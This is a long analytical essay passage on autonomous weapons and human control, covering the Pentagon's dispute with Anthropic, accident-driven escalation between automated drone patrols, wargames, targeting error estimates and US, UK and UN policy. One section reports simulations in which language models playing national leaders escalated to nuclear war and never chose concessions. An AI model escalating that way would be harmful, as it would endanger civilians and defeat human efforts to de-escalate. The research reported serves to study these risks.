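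The story also shows an experienced person with good information making the error that people fear from machines. Ramos acknowledges that software able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. Horowitz makes the opposing case that a weapon is better if it hits its intended target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old. Which of them is right depends on how often humans and machines make errors in the same streets, with the same enemy trying to hide, and few such comparisons exist. Ramos calls the limits of AI structural, but neither one mistaken human decision nor the failures of any one generation of software can establish that.

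Reliability was also at issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. It refused, and the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain.

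In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that the leading AI models of the time were not reliable enough to power them. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve reliability.

In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael recalls that Anthropic offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and then for a drone swarm. He rejected that approach because nobody could foresee every use over the next 20 years, and he wanted a supplier who would not "wig out in the middle". The government also objected on principle. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department insisted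 that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law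 to counter threats such as foreign sabotage. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

The two courts' concerns about the technology are easier to reconcile than their rulings. A company can train a model to refuse certain tasks before deployment, even if it has no access to the model afterward. The majority in Washington pointed to such refusals. The California court noted that the refusals at a public health agency came from Anthropic's commercial model, and that the Pentagon tests each model before using it.

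The government emphasised the danger that a weapon would fail to fire, while Anthropic emphasised the danger that it would fire at the wrong thing. A good test of reliability would measure both. Neither court ruled on whether Claude could recognise targets well enough. Horowitz thinks Anthropic was right about the limits of large language models, but doubts that the Pentagon was asking for weapons that ran on them. Because a drone may have no connection to a data centre, it usually recognises targets with a smaller program trained on particular objects, such as Russian tanks. We can therefore infer little from Claude's weaknesses about those of a drone like the Saker Scout.

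The dispute also offers limited support for the numbered argument. Michael's best examples were missiles in space and drones over a base, and he said Anthropic was willing to make an exception for the missile case. He and Anthropic disagreed over whether such cases justify permitting every lawful use.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

After the shooting in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told the company commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. If software chooses the target, nobody is in quite that position. An expert who gave evidence to the UK Parliament welcomed the British government's view that people cannot hand machines the responsibility for using weapons, since machines cannot bear it.

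Horowitz replies that somebody still decides to launch an autonomous weapon and answers for that decision, as with a bow and arrow or a guided missile. The laws of war require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm, whatever weapon they use. These rules work well for a Phalanx at sea, because the officer who switches it on has a good idea of what it will shoot, but less well for a drone that searches a town for an hour. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law, told the Financial Times that removing people from targeting decisions would put pressure on the rules about responsibility and foreseeability, even though no specific British commitment forbids it.

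The Cipher Brief's article proposes shifting responsibility towards the people who made the important choices, including developers, testers, commanders and policymakers. That is fairer than blaming an operator who had two seconds to decide. But it could spread blame so widely that nobody feels responsible, unless the force records in advance who accepted which risk.

Critics doubt that the Pentagon would hold anyone to account. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. When Schneider raised a similar doubt, Horowitz answered that if the Pentagon ignored the law, that would be a reason not to do business with it at all, rather than an objection to autonomous weapons in particular. But requiring human approval gives soldiers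 a chance to refuse an unlawful order. A force that removes them from the decision loses that protection, which matters most when the leadership is behaving badly.

### Judgement above the tactical level

Speed matters less as decisions get larger. Johnson (2022) uses Boyd's emphasis on orientation to criticise automating command, arguing that war is uncertain and often new, so commanders have to interpret it. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* cites the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, which states that a military decision is not merely a mathematical computation. A CSIS article goes further and predicts that human commanders will become more important as AI spreads, because machines cannot supply intuition or moral leadership.

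Many supporters of automation, including the American Security Project, expect software to take over tactical decisions and people to keep strategic ones. The serious disagreement is over the broader versions of hyperwar and the singularity, which also remove people from much of command.

A good defence of human command is that headquarters usually have time for it. Lists of things AI cannot do are a weaker defence on their own, because they go out of date. In the earlier planning example, 68 minutes passed between starting a plan with the software's help and striking the target, and a person's check took three of them. Removing the check would save about 4% of that time, which an opponent would hardly notice, while a mistake at that level could destroy the wrong building or widen the war.

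People may still hand these decisions to machines when they don't need to. Horowitz worries less about a rogue swarm than about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust its recommendations too much. The training and procedures that constrain soldiers in the field don't necessarily apply to a defence secretary reading a dashboard.

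## What happens when two automated forces meet

When two patrols of armed drones meet, each patrol's moves change what the other does next, so both can follow sensible defensive rules and still end up in a fight that nobody chose. A Phalanx gun shooting at a missile doesn't create this risk, because the missile is already attacking.

Suppose Blue and Red each fly three drones along a disputed line at sea, with 2 kilometres between the patrols. Each side controls its drones from a crewed ship, 20 kilometres from the opposing patrol, where a supervisor can stop them. Both sides have programmed the same four rules:

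1. Point a targeting radar at any drone that crosses the line.
2. If a targeting radar locks on, jam it and bring the other drones closer.
3. If approaching drones start jamming, fire at the jammer.
4. If a missile hits one of the patrol, fire at the opposing drones and the ship that controls them.

The missiles fly at 500 metres a second.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A navigation error takes a Blue drone across the line without Blue noticing. |
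| 1 s | A Red drone points its targeting radar at the intruder. |
| 2 s | Blue's software treats the radar as preparation to fire, jams it and moves the other drones closer. |
| 4 s | Red's software treats the jamming and the approach as an attack and fires. |
| 8 s | The missile destroys the Blue drone. |
| 9 s | Blue fires at the Red drones and at Red's ship. |
| 13 s | Blue's missiles destroy a Red drone. |
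| 14 s | Red fires at Blue's ship. |
| 49 s | Blue's missile reaches Red's ship. |
| 54 s | Red's missile reaches Blue's ship. |

If the first alarm sounds at 1 second and each supervisor needs 30 seconds to work out what is happening, neither understands it until 31 seconds. By then missiles are flying towards both ships. The supervisors can prevent further launches, but they can't stop the missiles already launched unless those can be aborted in flight.

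Apart from the navigation error, everything worked as designed. Testing each side's software separately would probably not have revealed the danger, because it comes from how the two sets of rules combine, and each side keeps its own rules secret.

Greater distance gives supervisors more time. If the patrols were 50 kilometres apart, Red's first missile would take 100 seconds to arrive, and both supervisors would understand the situation before it hit anything. The danger is greatest when weapons take effect before a person can interpret what is happening, as with short-range missiles, lasers, jamming and some cyberattacks.

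Leaders may also make the rules more dangerous during a crisis. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which leaders show toughness in negotiations by programming stricter red lines into their drones. One violation then triggers a response that crosses a deeper red line, and so on.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

In Foreign Policy (2018), Paul Scharre called this danger a "flash war" and compared it to a stock market crash. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour.

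Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, studied the trading records and quoted the regulators' account. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when the market was already unsettled, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

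High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began selling too. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the added volume made the fund's program sell more aggressively. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports regulators' finding that high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but bought only about 200 on balance. Under the program's rule, higher volume meant that the market could absorb more sales, but much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands.

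By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades. Buyers returned, and by 3:08 the price was almost back to its level before the plunge.

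The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), disputed the emphasis on the fund, which accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. This makes a single culprit less likely, and as with the two patrols, ordinary behaviour became dangerous in combination.

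Many individual shares kept falling after the five-second pause, and in 20 minutes investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators' observation that none of the market-wide trading halts had been triggered and that many firms used their own pauses. A firm that stops trading protects itself but leaves one fewer buyer for everyone else. In June 2010 regulators approved a rule, described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), that required every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

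The exchange could stop all E-mini trading at once because every trade passed through its computers, but no one can switch off both Blue's and Red's drones. A pause also cost traders little, and exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades afterwards. Low prices gave buyers a reason to step in, but nothing comparable gives two forces a reason to pull back after a missile has hit a ship.

### Wargames and simulations

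In 2020 the American research institute RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues that drew on a wargame with autonomous weapons. The speed of these weapons led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This is risky because a commander who switches a patrol to automatic as a threat also removes the person who might notice that the other side has misunderstood the signal.

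Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. They called the work exploratory. A single game can show how players might stumble into escalation, but not how often real commanders would.

More recent simulations have used AI models as the players. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played national leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Both sides chose their moves at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign limited to military targets, and an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war.

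GPT-5.2 also played differently in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war, its median peak escalation rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. No model ever chose any of the eight available moves that were concessions or forms of surrender. But the deadline games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The deadlines were also set in rounds rather than seconds, so Payne tested the effect of an approaching deadline, not the effect of machine speed.

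Even the general tendency to escalate may depend on the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. In the first two, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear attacks. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The question is worth answering because people also write the objectives of real automated forces, and a patrol ordered to hold a line may behave very differently from one ordered to watch it.

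### Fear of losing quickly

A fast war could also make leaders act dangerously even if no machine has made a mistake. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Michael Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory or defeat.

Suppose two equal forces of 100 drones fight according to Lanchester's equations. If Blue destroys 30 Red drones before Red can react, Blue wins with about 71 drones left. If the battle takes weeks, Red can bring in reinforcements or negotiate, but if it takes ten minutes, the first strike may settle it. Each side then has a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war, and knowing that the other side has the same reason makes striking first more attractive.

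Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies a similar argument to nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision may adopt launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before it arrives. They may also adopt pre-delegation, which lets lower commanders launch without further orders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

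Both measures make a false alarm more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre questions whether a machine would have made the same judgement and worries that a flash war would leave no way to call a timeout.

Horowitz expects states to be more tempted to trust launch decisions to a machine or a junior officer when they are less sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state has little reason to do this, but North Korea or Pakistan might have more. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test this prediction.

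### When automation gives leaders more time

Horowitz also presents the opposite case, in which software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives a leader longer to think. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and software confirms the launch in two minutes instead of seven, the leader gains five minutes to check for a false alarm. Armed forces also have strong reasons to keep control of their most destructive weapons.

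Automated defence can similarly give governments more time to decide, depending on what it shoots at. If rule 4 had limited the drones to shooting down incoming missiles, the clash would probably have ended with the loss of one Blue drone, and both governments could have spent days deciding how to respond. The dangerous part of the rule is the automatic attack on the ship. There is little defensive need to attack the ship immediately, because it will still be nearby a minute later.

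Another reply is that losing a drone may provoke less anger than losing a crew. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft, killing the Chinese pilot, and China detained the American crew after an emergency landing. In 2023 Russian fighters forced an American MQ-9 drone down in the Black Sea, but it had no crew who could be killed or captured. When Iran shot down another American drone in 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate.

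The 2019 case barely supports the reply, because American forces had been preparing to attack. States may also take more risks with drones because losing one matters less. If a clash between drones were a tenth as likely to start a war as a clash between crewed aircraft, but happened 20 times as often, the total risk would double. RAND's game suggested a related reason for caution, which is that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones.

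### Remedies that both sides might keep

A hotline between headquarters is cheap and requires neither side to give up weapons, so both have a reason to maintain one. It is too slow to help in the first minute of a clash, but it could prevent a second one. It works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

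Rules for encounters between automated forces could prevent the first clash. Some existing rules at sea require precautions such as onboard lookouts, and some agreements between the United States and China cover only crewed craft. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a wargame in which the think tank CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested possible replacements. It was set six years in the future, with an American carrier group supporting the Philippines against China and large uncrewed forces on both sides. The experts involved concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules even if China refused to adopt them or broke a promise to follow them.

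Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argues that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft that way in any case. The patrol example supports him, because the chain of events depends on both sides. If Red alone inspected intruders with a camera instead of a targeting radar, Blue would have nothing to jam and the chain would stop after one second.

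Neither side gains from a collision, so both have good reason to keep a rule that prevents collisions. A rule about keeping a distance is harder to sustain, because a state that wants to drive others out of disputed waters gains by flying close. Shugart (CNAS, 2024) acknowledges that successful agreements of this kind have been rare, and sees the most promise in rules that each side can verify. Radar can show whether a drone came within 500 metres, for example. By contrast, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method exists for verifying that an advanced military AI model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. An agreement should therefore restrict a craft's observable behaviour rather than its software.

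Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Both sides would benefit from learning that a strange manoeuvre was a fault, but neither would want to reveal rules that an enemy could exploit.

Automatic pauses are the hardest remedy to sustain. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American academic centre, suggests circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on the stock market's trading halts. But if Blue's drones stop firing for a minute and Red's do not, Red can attack for that minute without being fired on. Even a side that prefers peace may ignore the pause because it expects the other to cheat.

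A narrower pause would be easier to keep. After losing a drone, Blue's patrol could keep defending itself but wait 60 seconds before firing at a ship. The pause would end 68 seconds after the encounter began, so a supervisor who understood the situation at 31 seconds would have another 37 seconds to decide. A ship moving at 15 metres a second would travel only 900 metres during the pause, so Blue would lose little by waiting if its own ship could survive an attack in the meantime. If it could not, Red might use the pause to fire first.

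## Limits set before launch, in doctrine and law

The limits set on a weapon before launch usually cover where and for how long it may attack, which types of target it may choose and how many times it may strike. People can also write a delay into its software, such as a 60-second wait before firing at a ship, and a commander can set conditions for stopping, such as the loss of satellite navigation. The machine then chooses targets and fires at its own speed within those limits.

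Setting limits before launch is the main alternative to approving each shot. A person makes one decision about a whole set of possible attacks, sometimes with hours to think. If nobody supervises the weapon after launch, the human is out of the loop no matter how tight the limits are, but tight limits still reduce the harm a mistake can do.

### Automatic modes on ships and bases

Navies have long experience with such limits. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes automatic air defences that respond to incoming missiles and aircraft faster than a human operator could, and cites an estimate that 89 countries use them. Horowitz puts the number of militaries with autonomous weapons at about 40, so the two counts probably cover different equipment.

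When a crew switches a Phalanx gun to automatic, its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether the object could still hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum that the crew can adjust. The gun's range is only a kilometre or two, so these limits restrict it to nearby objects flying toward the ship at missile speed, as few civilian aircraft do.

Slow attack drones make those limits less protective. The drone in the fuel depot example flies at 50 metres a second, about as fast as many light aircraft. A crew that lowers the minimum speed to catch such drones also brings light aircraft and helicopters within the limits, and then needs another way to tell these aircraft from the drones.

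People can also fire a weapon at the wrong moment. During an exercise in 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri used its Phalanx gun to shoot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's engagement area.

On land, according to POST, Israel uses fixed guns for border defence and South Korea has tried them. These guns can automatically aim and fire at approaching people or vehicles. The area they cover is as tightly limited as a ship gun's, but that doesn't make up for a target type that includes civilians. A person walking towards a fence may be a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender.

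### The Swedish drone test

In an attack on the ground, the machine usually has to search a larger area containing more civilian objects. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a Swedish test in early 2026 of a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that can search for a target before attacking. BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone, and the start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the software. In a mission that took less than 320 seconds, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other objects it had found, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

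People had set the mission's parameters, including the type of vehicle to attack. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. The map counts as a limit only if the drone cannot attack outside the map's boundaries. Someone pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over. The pilot was therefore on the loop as long as the connection worked, but the software could complete the mission without communication.

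The test did not need machine speed. If the drone had sent back a picture of the vehicle and waited 20 seconds for approval, the mission would have taken about 6% longer. The software is mainly useful where jamming would block that picture.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how the software ranks targets, using what appears to be a separate demonstration in the Swedish winter. The drone scores each detected object using criteria that people can change for each mission. If an object with a higher score appears, the drone can switch to it without human approval.

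Some object always ranks first, even if every object is a poor match. A safe mission therefore also needs a minimum level of confidence and an instruction to return without attacking if no object meets that minimum.

When a target disappears from view, Scaleout's drone flies to the last known position and looks again. In field tests, it estimated targets' positions to within one or two metres. But a truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 300 metres in half a minute, and another vehicle may have reached the spot by the time the drone arrives. The software needs to recognise that vehicle as a valid target in its own right, without assuming that it is the original truck.

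The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was also limited, in a sense, to an area and a type of object. Those limits did little to protect people nearby, because the operators had chosen a city as the area and a civilian type of object as the target.

### Estimating wrong attacks

Before setting limits, a commander needs an idea of how many civilian objects fall within them. Suppose a group of drones may attack military trucks anywhere in an area of 4 square kilometres. The area contains 5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the software mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles it examines for military trucks. These numbers are illustrative:

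expected wrong attacks = area × civilian vehicles per square kilometre × misidentification rate

4 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.2

For an area of 4 square kilometres, the average is 0.2 wrong attacks per mission, or one every five missions. Doubling the area to 8 square kilometres doubles the average to 0.4. If the area is a circle and the commander doubles its radius instead, the area quadruples to 16 square kilometres and the average rises to 0.8.

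| Mission | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 square kilometres | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 8 square kilometres | 40 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 16 square kilometres | 80 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 4 square kilometres for an hour, with passing traffic | 140 | 1.4 | 76% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. The table also assumes that the drones examine every vehicle once and have enough weapons to attack everything they identify as a target.

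The last row shows the effect of movement. Suppose there are always 20 civilian vehicles in the area, and each takes ten minutes to drive through. Two new vehicles arrive every minute, so in an hour the drones examine the original 20 and 120 others. If the commander limits the mission to ten minutes, they examine only 40, and the expected number of wrong attacks falls from 1.4 to 0.4. A time limit can therefore matter as much as a geographic boundary.

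Vehicles also cluster. Suppose the area is empty on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth a traffic jam fills it with 200 civilian vehicles. The average is still 20 vehicles and 0.2 wrong attacks, but on the day of the jam the expected number of wrong attacks is two. A commander who knew the current traffic could postpone the mission that day, but one who relied on the average would not know to.

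Errors can cluster too, especially when every drone runs the same software. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the software mistakes a local model of delivery van for a military truck, and five of the 20 vehicles are vans of that model. The average number of mistaken attacks is again 0.2 (4% of five), but there is a 96% chance that the swarm attacks none of the vans and a 4% chance that it attacks all five.

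Asking a second drone to confirm each target would help little here because both drones can share the same fault, just as extra reviewers add nothing when they all read the same database entry. Scaleout describes sending updated recognition software to entire swarms without manual intervention, which can improve every drone but can also give them all the same new fault.

A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a fault even if nobody has foreseen it. If the drones may attack only twice, they can destroy at most two of the five vans, and the average falls to 0.08. But the cap also prevents them from destroying more than two real military trucks.

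The 1% error rate has to cover the whole time a drone observes a vehicle, because software that examines 30 images a second has many chances to make a mistake. A rate measured in good weather may also understate errors in fog, which Scaleout admits challenged its software, or against an enemy who disguises military trucks as civilian ones.

A commander with an accurate estimate would still have to decide whether the target justified the risk. The commander might accept an average of 0.2 wrong attacks to destroy a missile launcher about to fire on a city, but not to destroy an empty truck.

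### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

The two best-known standards for human involvement contain no such numbers. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the 2023 version, designers must also build an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a pre-set time frame and area that match its commander's intentions, and to stop or request further instructions if it cannot.

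The directive does not define a single appropriate level of human judgement. American officials defend this flexibility by arguing that a ship's gun and a drone over a city need different kinds of supervision. They also argue that a person can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases.

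Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV describes the American standard as falling far short of it. Meaningful human control has no agreed definition either. Most versions require a person to understand how the weapon will behave and to know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack. Stricter versions also require the person to be able to intervene in time.

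Suppose a commander sends 12 drones to attack radar vehicles in 4 square kilometres of farmland. The drones may search for 30 minutes and make no more than four attacks. The commander has an hour-old picture of the area and expects jamming to cut the radio link after ten minutes.

The American standard could allow this mission. The commander has chosen the place, time and type of target, and the drones stop by themselves after half an hour. If the drones have passed their tests and the commander's lawyers consider the risk to civilians acceptable, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require that anyone be able to recall them.

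Under a strict version of meaningful human control, the first 10 minutes could be acceptable but the next 20 would not, because nobody could intervene. The commander could comply by setting the drones to return as soon as they lose the link. Under a looser version, the full 30 minutes might be acceptable if the limits were tight enough, but the commander would probably need a newer picture of the area.

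If the same drones were allowed to search 40 square kilometres of suburbs for six hours and attack any military vehicle, the commander could not foresee what they would encounter. Any serious version of meaningful human control would therefore rule this out. A careful American commander should also reject it, but the decision would depend on what that commander and the Pentagon's reviewers considered appropriate.

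For a short mission in a quiet area, the main disagreement is therefore whether a person must be able to intervene after launch. The campaigners' standard, at least in its strict form, is stronger on that point, although a stop button can also become a formality. One person watching 12 drones may not notice a wrong attack until it is over. In that case, a shorter mission or a lower cap on attacks would probably protect civilians better than a stop button.

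### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon approved its revised targeting guidance in April 2026 without announcing it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. According to NDTV, the new text describes current practice as "human in the loop" and a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. That change would move people from in the loop to on the loop for some targeting tasks.

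The guidance also warns forces against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for following the laws of war whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This need not contradict the guidance, because the official was describing current practice and the new chapter concerns the future. But the statement doesn't define a critical decision or commit the department to keeping the practice.

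In early June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered an annual review of the directive. The stated aims include the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists four pillars of the wider policy, one of which requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and protected from unauthorised interference.

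In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of greater caution. That reading seems fair for the security and reliability of AI models, but the caution doesn't necessarily extend to human approval of attacks. A swarm that attacks without approval can still respect the chain of command if it stays within its commander's limits. The wording may also reflect the Pentagon's wish to stop suppliers from restricting its use of AI, the subject of its dispute with Anthropic.

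The 90 days ended in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced an updated directive by early December, so there is no public text showing whether the standard has changed. It may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting guidance. The 2023 directive remains the best public guide to American policy.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January.

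Sources disagree about whether Congress has to approve the command. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress, although the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation. The memo fits the second account because it allows the defence secretary to delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command in its annual defence bill.

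The command's approved mission is to integrate the armed forces and industry so that they can quickly build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems. That mission does not itself change how much human judgement an attack requires. It is more likely to affect human control by changing who sets the limits for autonomous weapons. If the command succeeds, many more officers will have to set them, including officers with little experience of how those weapons fail.

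### Britain's reported change

Britain's 2022 policy, as the Financial Times quotes it, requires only "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could already allow a weapon to choose its own targets within limits set by a person. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Several reports in mid-2026 nevertheless suggested that Britain was about to drop human approval, and Semafor reported that defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets.

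Carns also insisted that his remarks were consistent with existing policy and that Britain would stick to its rules. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the government said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. This definition allows a good deal of autonomy, because the government can decide that setting limits before launch is appropriate involvement.

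The British government began reviewing its regulations for uncrewed and autonomous military systems in February 2026. Andy Burnham has since become prime minister, and his government also treats military AI as a priority. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) describe a partnership that Burnham signed with Ukraine in August and another with the United States that he announced in September. The Ukrainian partnership lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Britain's defence investment plan also allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. None of this has changed the rule on human involvement, so the reports are better evidence of a debate in government than of a new policy.

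### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

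In September 2026 the group agreed on elements for a future instrument. According to Tom's Hardware, its report concluded that complying with the laws of war requires human judgement and control. This wording combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, so it leaves open whether a person must be able to intervene after launch.

Support for a treaty is broad. The month before the convention's Review Conference in November, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations, according to an International Committee of the Red Cross statement carried by Anews. Such resolutions are not binding, but the number shows that few states oppose negotiations.

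The Review Conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to a Swiss broadcaster cited by Yeni Şafak. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

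The United States and Russia have argued for years that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and make a new treaty unnecessary. Those laws do apply to a swarm, but they do not specify how long a machine may search without supervision or how large an area it may cover. These are the questions governments disagree on.

The Red Cross regretted the result and said that "the imperative to act remains". It wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its proposal would ban border guns that fire automatically at people, and Ukraine's Saker Scout when it searches for infantry and no person chooses the target. A swarm that attacks only radar vehicles could remain legal if its area of operation, duration and number of attacks were limited.

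The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate", while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement that left the path to a binding treaty open. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the group now has a deadline for producing a text, but the United States or Russia can still block a binding one at the end of the two years.

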